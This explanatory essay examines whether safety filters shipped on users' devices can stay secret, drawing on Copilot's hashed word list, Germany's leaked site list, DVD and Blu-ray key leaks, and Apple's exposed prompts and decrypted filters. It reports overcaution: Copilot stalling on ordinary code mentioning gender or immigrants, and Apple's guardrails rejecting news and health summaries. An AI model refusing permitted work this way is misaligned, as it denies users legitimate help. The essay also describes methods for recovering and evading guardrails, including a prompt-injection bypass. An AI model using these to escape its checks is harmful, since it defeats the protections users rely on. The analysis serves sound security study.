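# Keeping Safety Rules Secret When They Ship on Users' Devices

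## What a safety rule on a device is, and who may try to read it

On-device AI runs on the user's own phone or computer instead of on a company's servers. Google supplies Android phones with a small language model called Gemini Nano, and Microsoft offers one called Phi Silica on Windows. Apple builds a model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) into its phones, tablets and Macs. Each company adds guardrails, which are checks outside or around the model that block or change inputs, outputs or actions. A guardrail's rule set is what the check consists of, such as a list of banned words or the numbers inside a program that scores text for violence.

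When a chatbot runs on a server, its safety rules stay there and users see only the verdicts. A guardrail that runs on a phone needs its rules stored on the phone, which belongs to someone other than the vendor, often the person the rules restrict. Vendors generally prefer to keep the details secret. Makers of copy protection, anti-cheat software and antivirus programs faced the question of whether this is possible long before them.

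### The path of one request

Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, describes a diary app whose user types "Ugh, today was rough." Before passing on that sentence, the app gives the model the developer's instructions to help people write diary entries by asking about their day and, in a later version, to answer negative messages with empathy. Apple's guardrail treats the instructions, the user's words and any tool calls (the model's requests to use other functions of the app) as input. If the guardrail finds harmful content, the app receives an error and has to tell the user that it cannot continue.

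Otherwise the text reaches the model, which writes a reply. A guardrail on the output checks the reply before the app can show it, so it can still block harmful text when someone has crafted a prompt to get past the first check. The developer may add further checks, such as a list of forbidden keywords or a trained classifier (a program that sorts content into categories).

Google arranges its safety measures in much the same order. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, list three layers: safety training of the model itself, safety data in any later training for a particular app, and filters that examine both the prompt and the result. Only the filters are guardrails in the sense used here, because the other two layers work inside the model. In a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app complained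 that the model in a test version of iOS 27 refused to summarise users' own health data, and specified that the refusals came from the model and not from the guardrail. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read the rules, because they can look for a filter in storage, whereas a refusal that comes from training has no separate list or text behind it.

### Why the checks run on the device

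Privacy is the first reason vendors give for running safety filters on the device. Zhang and Couque write that Gemini Nano processes prompts without any server calls, and that the Android service around it cannot reach the internet directly and keeps no record of inputs or results. A filter on Google's servers would undo these protections, because the phone would have to send it the text. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* gives the same reason for running Scam Detection, which checks phone calls for signs of fraud, on the device, and adds that the warning has to arrive in real time.

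Speed also matters on the web. Google found that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, and gave this as its reason for putting Gemini Nano into version 137 of Chrome. The local model only produces signals, which Google's Safe Browsing service uses to reach a verdict. A vendor can therefore keep part of the judgement off the device if it is willing to require a connection. But if an assistant has to work offline, as on an aeroplane, any filter it uses must run entirely on the device.

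A vendor can run models both on the device and on its own servers. Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) announces that app developers can now use a larger model on Apple's servers, sending easy tasks to the phone and hard ones to the server within a single conversation.

### The forms a rule takes

Extraction means recovering a rule set from a device that holds it. What someone gains by doing this depends heavily on the form of the rules.

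| Form of rule | What the device holds | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Word list or pattern | Terms, names or templates that the filter compares with the text | Every forbidden term and, from the gaps, what the list lets through |
| Written prompt | Instructions to the model in ordinary language | The vendor's policy, often with its exceptions, though not how faithfully the model will follow it |
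| Hash list | Short fingerprints computed from forbidden items, easy to compute and hard to reverse except by guessing the item | The number of entries, and whether any item that the reader has or can guess is among them |
| Program code | The steps that lead to a verdict | The order of the checks and their exceptions, after the labour of understanding the program |
| Classifier weights with a threshold | Numbers that turn an input into a score, and the score at which blocking starts | The score of any input the reader cares to try, but no list of reasons |

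Real products mix these forms. Microsoft's guidance for Windows developers mentions on-device classification engines, a default blocklist, blocklists of terms or patterns, and system messages that steer a model in plain language. According to a separate Microsoft document, the classifier covers four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and assigns a severity level. Developers can keep the default threshold, "medium", or choose "low", which returns only content at levels 0 and 1. Microsoft also names a "high" threshold but does not make it available.

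All of that is public, and a developer can learn from it what the classifier looks for, but not how it will score a given sentence. An outsider can find that out through black-box queries, which show what a system does with an input but not how it decides. Someone who has the weights can also see the exact score behind each verdict, and so how close a blocked sentence came to passing. The weights are still a very large table of numbers and not an explanation, whereas a leaked word list can be understood without further work.

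### Confidentiality, integrity and resistance to evasion

Arguments about secret rules often fail to distinguish three properties. A rule has confidentiality if nobody reads it and integrity if nobody changes or removes it. It resists evasion if nobody gets forbidden content past it, whether or not they have read it. Collberg's *Engineering Code Obfuscation* names confidentiality and integrity as the goals of software protection. *Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) describes reverse engineering as a violation of confidentiality and tampering as a violation of integrity. Neither account includes evasion, which is understandable because a cryptographic key or a licence check does not have to judge what people write.

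Google's Scam Detection comes close to having confidentiality alone. Google's *Use Scam Detection* describes the feature only as based on knowledge of how scammers operate, so the criteria are at least unpublished, though they may still be readable. The phone's owner can switch the feature off, even during a call. Google warns that it misses some scam calls and that scammers constantly change their tactics.

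Microsoft's ceiling on severity has integrity but lacks the other two properties. Anyone can read where the ceiling is, but an app developer cannot raise it. Microsoft describes even the strict setting as lowering the risk of harmful content, not eliminating it. The integrity also holds only against the app developer, and an owner who controls the whole computer is a stronger opponent.

A rule can resist evasion without being secret or specially protected against change. In its talk, Apple recommends that an app offer people a list of built-in prompts instead of a free text box. Everybody can read the list, and users have nothing to rephrase or disguise. The list has no special protection against change, because it is part of the app and an owner who alters the app can alter the list too. Collberg gives a comparable example of a user who modifies Snapchat so that it saves pictures it should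 have deleted.

Secrecy removes one aid to evasion, but it doesn't make a weak rule effective. 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections* reports that security researchers got past Apple's on-device filters in 76% of 100 trials without being certain how the filters worked, and that Apple has since hardened them.

### The people who want to read the rules

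A device's owner who tries to read the rules usually wants to find out which one blocked something harmless, because the phone gave no explanation. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, another thread on Apple's forum, developers reported that the guardrails rejected mainstream political news and any article about someone's death, with only a vague message.

An auditor is an outsider who examines rules for errors, bias or overreach, with or without the vendor's consent. Auditors ask the same question on behalf of everyone else. A competitor is more interested in the design than in any single verdict. Falcarin and colleagues list algorithms, designs and implementations among the things someone can take from a vendor by reverse engineering.

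An outsider may also buy the same device to study it. That person may be a hobbyist or an academic, and people outside Apple have extracted the filters it ships. Others may have money at stake, as in the trade in video-game cheats. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this trade is worth $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

Security researchers call all these readers man-at-the-end attackers, meaning attackers who control the device on which the protected software runs. The name plays on "man in the middle", an attacker who intercepts network traffic between two honest parties. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2020) describes a man-at-the-end attacker as able to run any analysis tool, inspect and alter the stored software, and watch and change its internal state while it runs. The defender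 therefore cannot trust the operating system or anything else on the machine, and has to rely on protections inside the software itself or on a remote server. Collberg concludes that the attacker will eventually compromise every asset and that defences can at best delay this. He gives the same warning about tamper-resistant hardware.

Most phone owners have neither the skill nor the wish to do any of this. That is reassuring for integrity, because disabling a filter on one phone affects only that phone. But if every device carries the same rule set, one person who can read it can end its confidentiality by publishing it.

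Who may try to read a rule also depends on whom it restrains. A filter on what an assistant may write restrains the device's owner, who may want to remove it. Scam Detection protects the owner, who has no reason to attack it, but a scammer can buy the same model of phone, study it and use what he learns against other people's phones. A lock on the owner's phone would not help much against the scammer unless it also kept him out of the phone he bought.

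### Kerckhoffs's principle and why rules fit it badly

In January 1883, Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher in his article *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else counts as public knowledge.

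Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of a system's material part, such as its tables, dictionaries and machines, and not of its key. He argued that if too many people have these things, any military engagement may compromise them. He therefore wanted the French army to replace its code dictionary with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

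A rule set is much more like that dictionary than like a key. A key is short and arbitrary, so two correspondents can change it whenever they like, and a well-chosen new key is unrelated to the old one. A list of forbidden words has to name what the vendor wants to block, so next month's list will look much like this month's, and anyone who has read the old one has read most of the new one. The vendor also gives the list to every customer. Each verdict from a filter reveals a little about the rule behind it, while a sound cipher does not leak its key to people who watch it work. Petitcolas takes from Kerckhoffs the general lesson that a system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace, and a long rule set on millions of phones meets neither condition.

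Under the principle, a rule should work even when everyone knows it. Encrypting the rule set doesn't achieve this. It leaves only a key to hide, but the phone needs that key to read and apply the rules. Apple's list of built-in prompts meets the standard. A filter for open-ended language seldom will, because someone who knows exactly which words it catches can choose others.

Vendors say little about their reasons for secrecy. 9to5Mac could only guess that Apple withholds the details for security. According to TechRound, Google's engineers say that criminals study each defence and then adjust to it, which is a real reason for secrecy. Intellectual property is another. Habit may well be a third. Canavese and colleagues found reliance on obscurity throughout the software-protection industry, where most vendors' licences forbid customers to publish reverse-engineering reports on the products.

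The better argument for secrecy is that it can help even if it is temporary. As Canavese and colleagues explain, software protections aim to delay attackers and make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Kerckhoffs answered a version of this argument from some of his contemporaries, who held that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher needs to resist only that long, and that changing the key would make up for the cipher's weakness. He replied that many messages stay sensitive for longer, that breaking one message lets the enemy read every later one under the same key, and that nobody should count on being able to change keys at will during a long campaign.

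For rules on a phone, the same dispute depends on two lengths of time. One is the time to exposure, from the release of a rule set until someone first publishes a reading of it. The other is the time the vendor takes to ship a rule set different enough to make that reading out of date. Apple announced improved guardrails in February 2026, according to its *Foundation Models updates*, and promised further improvements that June.

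## Hashed lists of forbidden words and sites

To delay exposure of its list of forbidden words or sites, a vendor can ship a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself, so that anyone who opens the file won't see the originals. A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint, and the same text always gives the same fingerprint. The device can therefore hash each word that a user types, or each web address that a browser requests, and block it if the fingerprint is in the list.

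A good hash function gives unrelated fingerprints to two inputs that differ by a single character. This stops a reader from getting closer to an entry by trying similar words, but it also limits the filter to exact matches. If the list contains a word but not its plural, the plural gets through unless the filter reduces both to one form before hashing.

### Why a reader can guess the entries

Someone who cannot reverse a fingerprint can still hash a guess and check whether the result is on the list, just as the filter does with the user's words. Trying many likely entries this way is called a dictionary attack. The vendor cannot rule it out, because the device must be able to hash words and compare them with the list to enforce the rule.

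Hashing people's names raises the same problem. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), which analyses how the Australian Bureau of Statistics could match records about the same person, calls it a persistent misunderstanding that hashes can't be reversed. A hash is irreversible only if the input was chosen at random, with every possibility equally likely, from a set too large to try in full. Australia has fewer than 400,000 surnames in use, and a computer can hash all of them in seconds. In 2024, staff of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, similarly warned companies that hashed phone numbers are not anonymous.

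Min-entropy measures how hard something is to guess. If p is the probability of the most likely possibility, the min-entropy is −log₂ p, in bits. For a word picked at random from a list of 200,000, p is 1/200,000 and the min-entropy is about 17.6 bits. A random 128-bit key has 128 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so there are about 1.7 × 10³³ times as many possible keys as words. A computer that could hash the whole word list in a thousandth of a second would need more than 10²² years to try all the keys.

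The figure of 17.6 bits is also a maximum, because it assumes that the blocked words were drawn at random. Blocklists aren't made that way, and a reader trying to guess the entries will start with slurs and obscenities. If the most likely word has a probability of 1 in 100, the min-entropy is only 6.6 bits, however many other candidates there are. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017), which examines a record-matching scheme at Britain's Office for National Statistics, sets the minimum for safety at 112 bits. An entry would need seven words drawn at random from the list of 200,000 to reach that minimum. It would then be safe from guessing but useless as a rule, because hardly anyone would ever type it.

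Recovering the words in a whole list is no harder than recovering a single entry, since a reader can hash each guess once and compare it with all the fingerprints. Password databases prevent this by mixing a different random value into each entry before hashing. A filter that did the same would have to hash every typed word once for each entry. For a list of 1,170 entries and 200,000 candidate words, the reader would have to compute 234 million hashes instead of 200,000, which is still little work for a modern computer.

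The vendor can also make each guess harder to compute. *Hashmarks* (2023), a proposal for publishing the answers to high-stakes AI tests only in hashed form, recommends hash functions designed to take a lot of time or memory. If one hash took a second, a single machine would need a little over two days to try 200,000 words. A one-second delay might be worthwhile for test answers, which people check only occasionally. But a phone would face the same delay for every word it checked, so a 100-word message would take more than a minute and a half.

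### The 1,170 words in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. When GitHub released a preview in June 2021, the language model ran on servers, but the extension that connected it to the programmer's editor contained a hashed list of words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University who had already studied security flaws in Copilot's suggestions, found the list and worked out what it contained by the end of the year, so the contents stayed secret for about six months at most.

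According to NYU's *Banned*, the list had 1,170 entries and applied both to what programmers wrote and to what Copilot produced. Besides offensive terms, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "not a very sophisticated approach" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text. He guessed that, altruism aside, the reason was that no company wanted to be the subject of the next viral thread about AI going wrong. He did not think regulation was the cause.

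That worry had some basis. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes tests of Codex, the OpenAI model from which Copilot was developed. When researchers gave it the first line of a function named "gender", its completions often assumed that there were only two genders. For a function named "race", most completions included "White", and several offered only "white", "black" or "none". The paper suggests training the model not to respond to some sensitive prompts. A word list gets a similar result with less work but much more crudely, because it cannot distinguish a program that sorts people by race from one that checks for discrimination.

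The exposure seems to have done little harm. Knowing that Copilot stops at "liberal" is not dangerous, and the obvious slurs were never a secret. The public also learned that the filter covered ordinary political words and place names, which GitHub had not announced.

Programmers kept running into the filter, or something like it, with no list to consult. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's site, users reported that suggestions stopped in files containing "gender" or "sex". One worked in fashion, where age and gender are ordinary data. The user who filed the complaint called the behaviour a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". Another user offered a workaround, so the secrecy was not preventing evasion.

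In *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, a developer writing as zibowangkangyu describes a more careful test. The developer asked Copilot for a series of nearly identical functions, each returning one statistic about Canadian cities. Copilot completed the ones for population, age, income and university education but stalled at "immigrant" and "transgender". To check whether those statistics were just rarer in the code Copilot had learned from, the developer tried the percentage of data scientists, which is rarer still, and Copilot completed that function. This is good evidence for a rule about sensitive words, though the developer was not certain of the cause. Querying Copilot from the outside cannot show whether a word list, a classifier or the model's training is responsible.

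GitHub has since described a different arrangement, which Salva explains in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*. Prompts go to a proxy server run by GitHub, which checks them for hate speech, sexual content, violence and signs of self-harm before they reach the model. Replies return through the same server, which cuts short or discards any that fail its checks. In 2026, GitHub's *Application card* for the feature still mentioned content filters without naming the words they look for or the criteria they use.

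Moving a check to a server hides it from anyone who examines the extension, although users can still probe it one word at a time. GitHub could do this easily because Copilot already needed a connection.

### Germany's list of websites

A German federal agency, called the Bundesprüfstelle für jugendgefährdende Medien (BPjM) in 2014, keeps an index of media harmful to young people. The index covered about 3,000 films, 900 printed works, 400 games and 400 audio recordings. The agency published most of it in a magazine that any large German library held, but kept the online entries secret. Motherboard's *Germany Is Threatening the New Geocities Over a Secret Censorship List* dates the secret list to 2005 and reports that search engines and makers of home routers received it. Router software hashed the address of each site a user requested and blocked the site if the hash was on the list.

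The official reason for the secrecy was that a public list would guide people to the material it was meant to restrict. The law firm Baker McKenzie calls this the "booster effect" in an article about the agency's ban on an AI image generator. Copilot's list posed no such danger because a forbidden word, unlike a forbidden web address, does not lead readers to the content.

In July 2014 an anonymous person published the online list in plain text. In *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the leaker gave the motive as mainly technical curiosity. Getting the list and understanding its format took two evenings. Gathering candidate addresses took few hours in total, spread over several months. The leaker said the task was easier than first-semester computer science homework and was amazed that nobody had done it before.

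Published figures for the size of the list vary. Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites* (2014) gives more than 3,000 addresses, while Motherboard gives both nearly 3,000 and about 3,700. The person decoding the list tried to identify every domain, but the interview and the two news reports don't give the share of hashed entries that remained unread.

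The list was exposed about nine years after it was started, a far longer gap than for Copilot. This was probably due more to a lack of interest than to better protection, since exposing the list took so little work. The agency sent out an updated online list every month, but this didn't protect it either, because web addresses are public and anyone who has collected enough of them to decode one edition can decode most of the next.

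Kyle Drake, whose company Neocities hosted the published list, told Motherboard that the agency had relied on outdated hash functions. That criticism is fair, but a newer function of the ordinary, fast kind would have made almost no difference because, as Drake also pointed out, the possible entries were all existing websites, and people can collect those.

The plain text showed that much of the list was outdated or broken. Techdirt reports that the questionable content was still accessible on only about 50–60% of the domains. About 10% had no registered owner, another 10% were parked (registered but without a real site), and about 20% provided no content. Some entries had never worked. Several ended in a stray slash, so their fingerprints did not match the real addresses. In another, someone at the agency had apparently written "any name" in German as a placeholder for all of a site's subdomains,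 and the filter blocked only the address containing those literal words.

Other entries blocked too much. The list covered the whole marketplace of Discogs, a large music database, possibly because of one album banned in Germany. It also included a domain that had stopped hosting pornography at least three years earlier and now hosted a photo app's website. For some YouTube accounts, however, the list included the account page but not the offending videos. Hashing made such mistakes harder to notice, because a router maker that received only the hashes could not read the entries to check them.

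The German media regulators' youth-protection commission threatened netzpolitik.org with a criminal complaint over its link to the list, and the site removed the link. The commission also told Neocities that the list included addresses of child abuse material and that every address on it was illegal under German law. The anonymous reader knew of no domain with child abuse material, but had given up checking the sites by hand. According to *BPjM-Leak*, a follow-up on netzpolitik.org, Drake could not determine whether hosting the list was legal in the United States. He and the reader agreed to take the addresses down for the time being, but other sites already had copies.

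The exposure embarrassed the agency but did not end the system. The agency has since been renamed, and Baker McKenzie describes the same module as a key tool for passing the secret entries to search engines and makers of youth-protection software. A firewall manual from Rohde & Schwarz still offered the module as a blocking category in 2026.

In both cases, hashing did not stop a curious person with some skill, but it kept a programmer whose suggestions had stopped, or the owner of a wrongly listed site, from looking up the reason. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) finds a related gap in the on-device blocklist designs that researchers had proposed. None of them included proofs of where the entries came from or a way for outsiders to audit them. The designs relied on whoever ran the list not to add entries that did not belong there.

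### Entries that an outsider cannot enumerate

Hashing hides a list if outsiders can't enumerate the possible entries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes this condition for a proposed device that hashes an AI data centre's traffic so that an inspector can check it without reading it. If the device hashed a model's output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the inspector could recover the text by guessing, because a model typically has a vocabulary of only about 200,000 tokens. If it hashed the traffic in blocks of 100 network frames (the packets in which data travels), there would be far too many possible blocks to try.

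A filter for ordinary language can't use the same remedy, because the fingerprint of a long passage matches only that exact passage, and a user can get past it by changing a comma. Some systems tolerate small changes by using perceptual hashes, which give similar inputs similar fingerprints. But most of the designs compared in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* are vulnerable to false matches, largely because they use perceptual hashes.

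Hashing therefore suits only rules that look for exact copies of particular long or random items. For example, a company could ship hashes of its randomly generated passwords to stop an assistant from repeating them, and anyone who read the list would learn only how many passwords there were. Apple's 2021 plan to match images on its phones against hashes of known abuse images depended on the same condition.

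## Encrypted rules whose key is on the same device

Encryption avoids the weakness of hashed lists because nobody can test guesses without the key. A list encrypted with a good cipher looks like random data, even if every entry is a common swear word. Encryption also works for any kind of rule, including written prompts and classifier weights, which the device couldn't use if they were hashed.

With ordinary encryption, a phone needs the key to decrypt a list of forbidden phrases before it can check a sentence against it. The vendor therefore has to hide a short key on the phone instead of a long rule set. An owner who controls the phone can look for that key, or for the decrypted list while the phone is using it.

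Encrypting the rules still helps somewhat, because a short key is easy to replace, as Kerckhoffs wanted. But the film industry has found twice that this benefit is limited when customers hold the key.

### DVDs and the Content Scramble System

Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS) so that only licensed players could show them. As *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999) explains, every player contained a small set of player keys, which it tried on each new disc. A working player key unlocked the disc's own key, which gave access to the film. The player keys therefore had to be on viewers' own devices, including in programs for home computers.

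Widescreen Review reports that a Norwegian group called Masters of Reverse Engineering took apart a software DVD player from Xing Technologies and found an unencrypted key in it. Encrypting that key would have left the same problem, because the player would then have needed a second key to unlock the first. Jon Johansen and two others published DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The Berkman Klein Center's *Informal DeCSS History Timeline* lists a story about the break on Slashdot on 30 October 1999 and one in *Wired* two days later. That was about three years after the first DVD players went on sale in late 1996.

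Some of the programmers who followed the break had no interest in copying films. A group called LiViD was writing a free DVD player for Linux, and a participant in its forum said they only wanted to view what they had paid for.

In principle, the studios could have pressed future discs that did not support a leaked player key. But *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, which appeared on 8 November 1999, showed that the cipher was so weak that an attacker hardly needed a player's key. CSS keys were only 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities, and flaws in the cipher reduced the work further. Switching to a stronger cipher would have left every existing player unable to show new films. CSS met none of the three conditions in Cryptosmith's teaching notes, *Examples of Weak Crypto with DVDs*, which advise that secret keys should be physically protected, changeable and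 hard to guess.

According to Electronic Design's *An Example Of Broken Security*, DeCSS made illegal copying possible for much of the public. That is surely right, though the number of copies people made because of it is much harder to establish.

### High-definition discs and AACS

HD DVD and Blu-ray, the high-definition formats that went on sale in 2006, used a stronger system called AACS. Its 128-bit keys were too long to find by trying every possibility, and its designers had planned for leaks. According to *AACS*, part of a series by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, every player could decrypt a disc unless the AACS authority had blacklisted that player. A method called traitor tracing helped the authority work out which player a leaked key had come from.

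The first attackers extracted title keys, which decrypt individual films, from player software. Princeton CITP explains that this was cumbersome because someone with the necessary skill had to get hold of each disc and publish its key. In February 2007, less than a year after the first players went on sale, a person writing as Arnezami published a processing key, which a player derives from its own keys in order to decrypt a film. Because of a quirk in how the authority had chosen these keys, this one key could apparently be used to decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market.

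The authority responded by issuing new keys. According to *HD-DVD Processing Keys Getting Some Late Play* (2007), the published key worked only for discs made before 23 April 2007. The replacement caused little disruption because the key had come from a software player, so the authority could revoke it without disabling anyone's hardware player. *Update On The Leaked HD-DVD Key* (2007), on bartbusschots.ie, relays this explanation from a BBC interview with an AACS executive. Revoking a key taken from a hardware player would have disabled that model for the customers who owned it.

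Freedom to Tinker describes how the authority also tried to shut down websites that published the old key, and how users of the link-sharing site Digg forced the site to back down after it removed a story. *AACS group will fight bloggers* (Smalley, 2007) reports that thousands of websites published the key. By then the authority had replaced the key, which no longer opened newly made discs.

Boing Boing's *New AACS processing key leaks onto the net* (2007) reports that the replacement key was public by 30 May. Counting from 23 April, it lasted at most 37 days. Boing Boing's explanation is that every manufacturer has to hide its keys perfectly, while an attacker needs to find only one mistake in the player that hides them worst.

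AACS is better evidence than CSS about keys on devices, because a bad cipher could explain the failure of CSS. AACS had long keys and a working procedure for replacing them, but people still found the keys in the players, without needing to break the cipher.

Revocation protected new films for a few weeks, which had some value because many people want to see a film as soon as it comes out, but it couldn't protect discs already sold. It would help a safety filter less, because a new version of a word list repeats most of the old one. Traitor tracing, which relies on different players having different keys, doesn't work as well for a safety filter either. A published word list looks the same whichever phone it came from, unless the vendor puts slightly different entries on each.

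### Apple's readable prompts, August 2024

Apple was shipping readable word lists years before it had a language model to filter. *Engrave Condition* (2022), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes a list of profanities in version 14.8 of the iPhone's software. Apple used the list to put asterisks in the captions of its assistant, Siri. Citizen Lab then tested those words on a different filter, which Apple applies to engravings on its products, and discovered rules that its earlier tests had missed.

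On 29 July 2024 Apple released a test version of macOS 15.1 with some features of Apple Intelligence, its collection of AI tools. A Reddit user looking through the system files found what appeared to be the language model's instructions, written in plain English and readable without defeating any protection. *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (2024), an entry on Simon Willison's blog, reported the find on 6 August, so the instructions were exposed within eight days. *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts*, which collects press reports and reactions, puts the number of files at 29, several of which contain prompts.

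Some of the prompts dealt only with style, such as one that limited message summaries to ten words. Others were safety rules. The prompt for a feature that makes stories from a user's photos forbade religious, political, violent or sexual content and anything "negative, sad or provocative". Another required the model to label each request for an image as safe or unsafe and to list which of twelve categories an unsafe request violated, including drugs, hate, self-harm and weapons.

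The politeness of the prompts and the instruction "Do not hallucinate" (do not invent facts) amused readers most. Willison wrote on his blog that the image filter was easy to trick. heise online's *AI* reported experts' doubts that a model could follow such instructions reliably. *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* raised the possibility that the files were left over from development and had no effect on what users saw.

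According to one press report, users could read the files but not alter them, so the prompts had lost their confidentiality but kept their integrity, at least against ordinary users.

Some of the prompts had leaked even earlier, and encrypting the files on the Mac would not have prevented that. AppleInsider reported in *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* that it had obtained summarisation prompts from people familiar with the project before Apple announced it in June.

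### Apple's encrypted filters, June 2025

By mid-2025, Apple was encrypting the safety filters of Apple Intelligence. A researcher decrypted them and published a copy dated 28 June 2025. Apple hasn't said when or why it began encrypting them, so the embarrassment over the prompts is only a possible reason.

The decrypted files were mostly phrases and patterns, with separate sets for different features, languages and regions. Depending on the rule, a match could make the system reject a request, delete the offending words or replace them. One reader in *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the link-sharing site Tildes, thought the files included at least the rules for what the image generator would refuse to draw, with many slurs and insults among them.

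Another reader compared two regional lists for the feature that suggests email replies. The American list blocked "black americans", "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and the Danish list blocked the same phrases in Danish. The reader had expected the Danish rules to cover the groups that Danes are prejudiced against, and concluded that Apple's only aim was to avoid bad press in America. Dolan-Gavitt had guessed that GitHub had a similar motive for its list.

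*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a technical report Apple published in July 2025, gives a different account. It describes consulting legal, language and cultural experts for each region and having people in each one try to provoke harmful output. It also mentions an "overrides list". Apple may add terms to this list while it works on a newly discovered problem for the next version of a model, so that a slur triggers a warning in the writing tools or stops the user from making an emoji of it. On this account, word lists are a stopgap alongside Apple's trained guardrail models, which makes a crude translation of American terms less surprising. Still, the Danish list is evidence that the regional work had not reached every feature. That evidence comes from one reader's comparison of one feature in two countries, so it can't settle how common such gaps were.

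In the same discussion, one reader thought that people could use the files to find harmless content that the filters blocked, or to disguise forbidden content so that it passed. Another suggested that developers could copy Apple's rules into their own products, and that critics could look for slurs that Apple had missed. The first reader had initially wondered whether Apple used these filters to report illegal content on people's devices, but corrected this after learning more. Keeping a file secret invites such guesses, which sometimes harm the vendor more than the file's contents would.

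Apple seems not to have commented on the publication, and the July report doesn't mention it. Apple did respond when another researcher recovered an undisclosed list of phrases that the iPhone keyboard won't suggest. It told Reuters that the keyboard avoids suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive, according to *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026).

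The filters have changed since 2025. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an app developer wrote that requests that had worked a few weeks earlier began failing around the release of version 26.5 of the iPhone and Mac software. The reply recommended filing a report. The failures are evidence of new rules or thresholds, but not of a new key or a different way of storing the filters.

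Apple leaves many other model files unencrypted. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems, which do jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting battery use, and found the learned numbers in plain form in 368 of them. The rest may not be encrypted either, because the scan couldn't interpret every format and recognised no encryption in any of them. The study also found the score, 0.85, at which the American text-message filter classes a message as promotional. All 22 iPad files in one format were identical to the iPhone versions.

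Agyemang and colleagues reported three other issues to Apple, including the exposure of internal build labels, and Apple replied that none crossed a security boundary. The researchers did not report the readable weights. Apple's encryption of its word lists therefore looks like a special case, perhaps because a journalist can quote a word list but not a table of weights.

### How the cases compare

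| What came out | Time to exposure | Replacing the key | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS keys, 1999 | About 3 years | Pointless, because the cipher was weak | Easy illegal copying, of uncertain extent |
| First AACS processing key, 2007 | Less than a year | Fairly cheap, because the key came from a software player | All discs already on sale became open to copying |
| Replacement AACS key, 2007 | At most 37 days | Another round of new keys | Newer discs became open too |
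| Apple's prompts, 2024 | At most 8 days | No key to replace | None documented |
| Apple's filters, 2025 | At most 11 months from the first test version | Cheap by software update, with no sign of whether Apple did it | None documented |

The weakest system lasted longest, and a replacement key in the strongest lasted little more than a month, so the strength of the cipher doesn't explain the times. By 2007 an experienced community was looking for AACS keys, and it could build on its earlier work when the key changed. The same should hold for filters on a phone. Somebody who has found out how a device decrypts one version can reuse most of that work on the next, so a vendor that changes only the key shouldn't expect the new one to last another eleven months.

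Apple has two advantages over the film studios. It can replace a filter and its key on phones it has already sold, and it doesn't rely on dozens of licensed manufacturers to be careful. But it ships many of the same files to several kinds of device, so someone trying to read them can choose the device that is easiest to examine. The readable prompts of 2024, for example, were found on a Mac.

The difference in harm comes mainly from what the key protected. A decrypted film is the product the studio wanted to sell, so every copy may cost it money, whereas a decrypted word list is harmful only if someone uses it to produce or spread something the filter would have stopped. There is no documented case of this for Apple's prompts or filters. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since anyone who quietly used the list to get past the rules would have no reason to say so. But the stakes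 were also low. Most people who want to type a slur already know the word, and 9to5Mac describes a team that later evaded the filters without being sure how they worked.

Encryption changed who could read Apple's rules. In 2024 anyone with the test version could open the files, but in 2025 reading them required the skill to decrypt them, until someone with that skill published the result.

### Sending the key later

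A vendor can deliver the key separately from the encrypted file. Securing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* describes the scheme Apple offers to outside developers who want to protect the models in their apps. Apple keeps the key on its server, and the device downloads it when the user first launches the app, so someone who has only a copy of the app can't read the model.

For a safety filter, this would let the vendor refuse the key to a device it distrusts, but the device would have to connect once. It would not keep out someone who buys an ordinary phone and starts the app, because the phone then has both the model and the means to decrypt it. Special hardware can keep a key out of the operating system's reach. Without it, the key's secrecy depends on how hard it is to follow the software that handles the key. In its scheme, Apple heavily obfuscates that software, deliberately making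 it hard to understand.

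## Obfuscated code: what can be proved and how long it holds

A vendor could obfuscate a whole filter, as well as the software that handles a key. The obfuscated filter would work as before, but its word list and thresholds would be mixed into code that is hard to understand. The phone would run that code directly, so there would be no separate list to open and no key to find.

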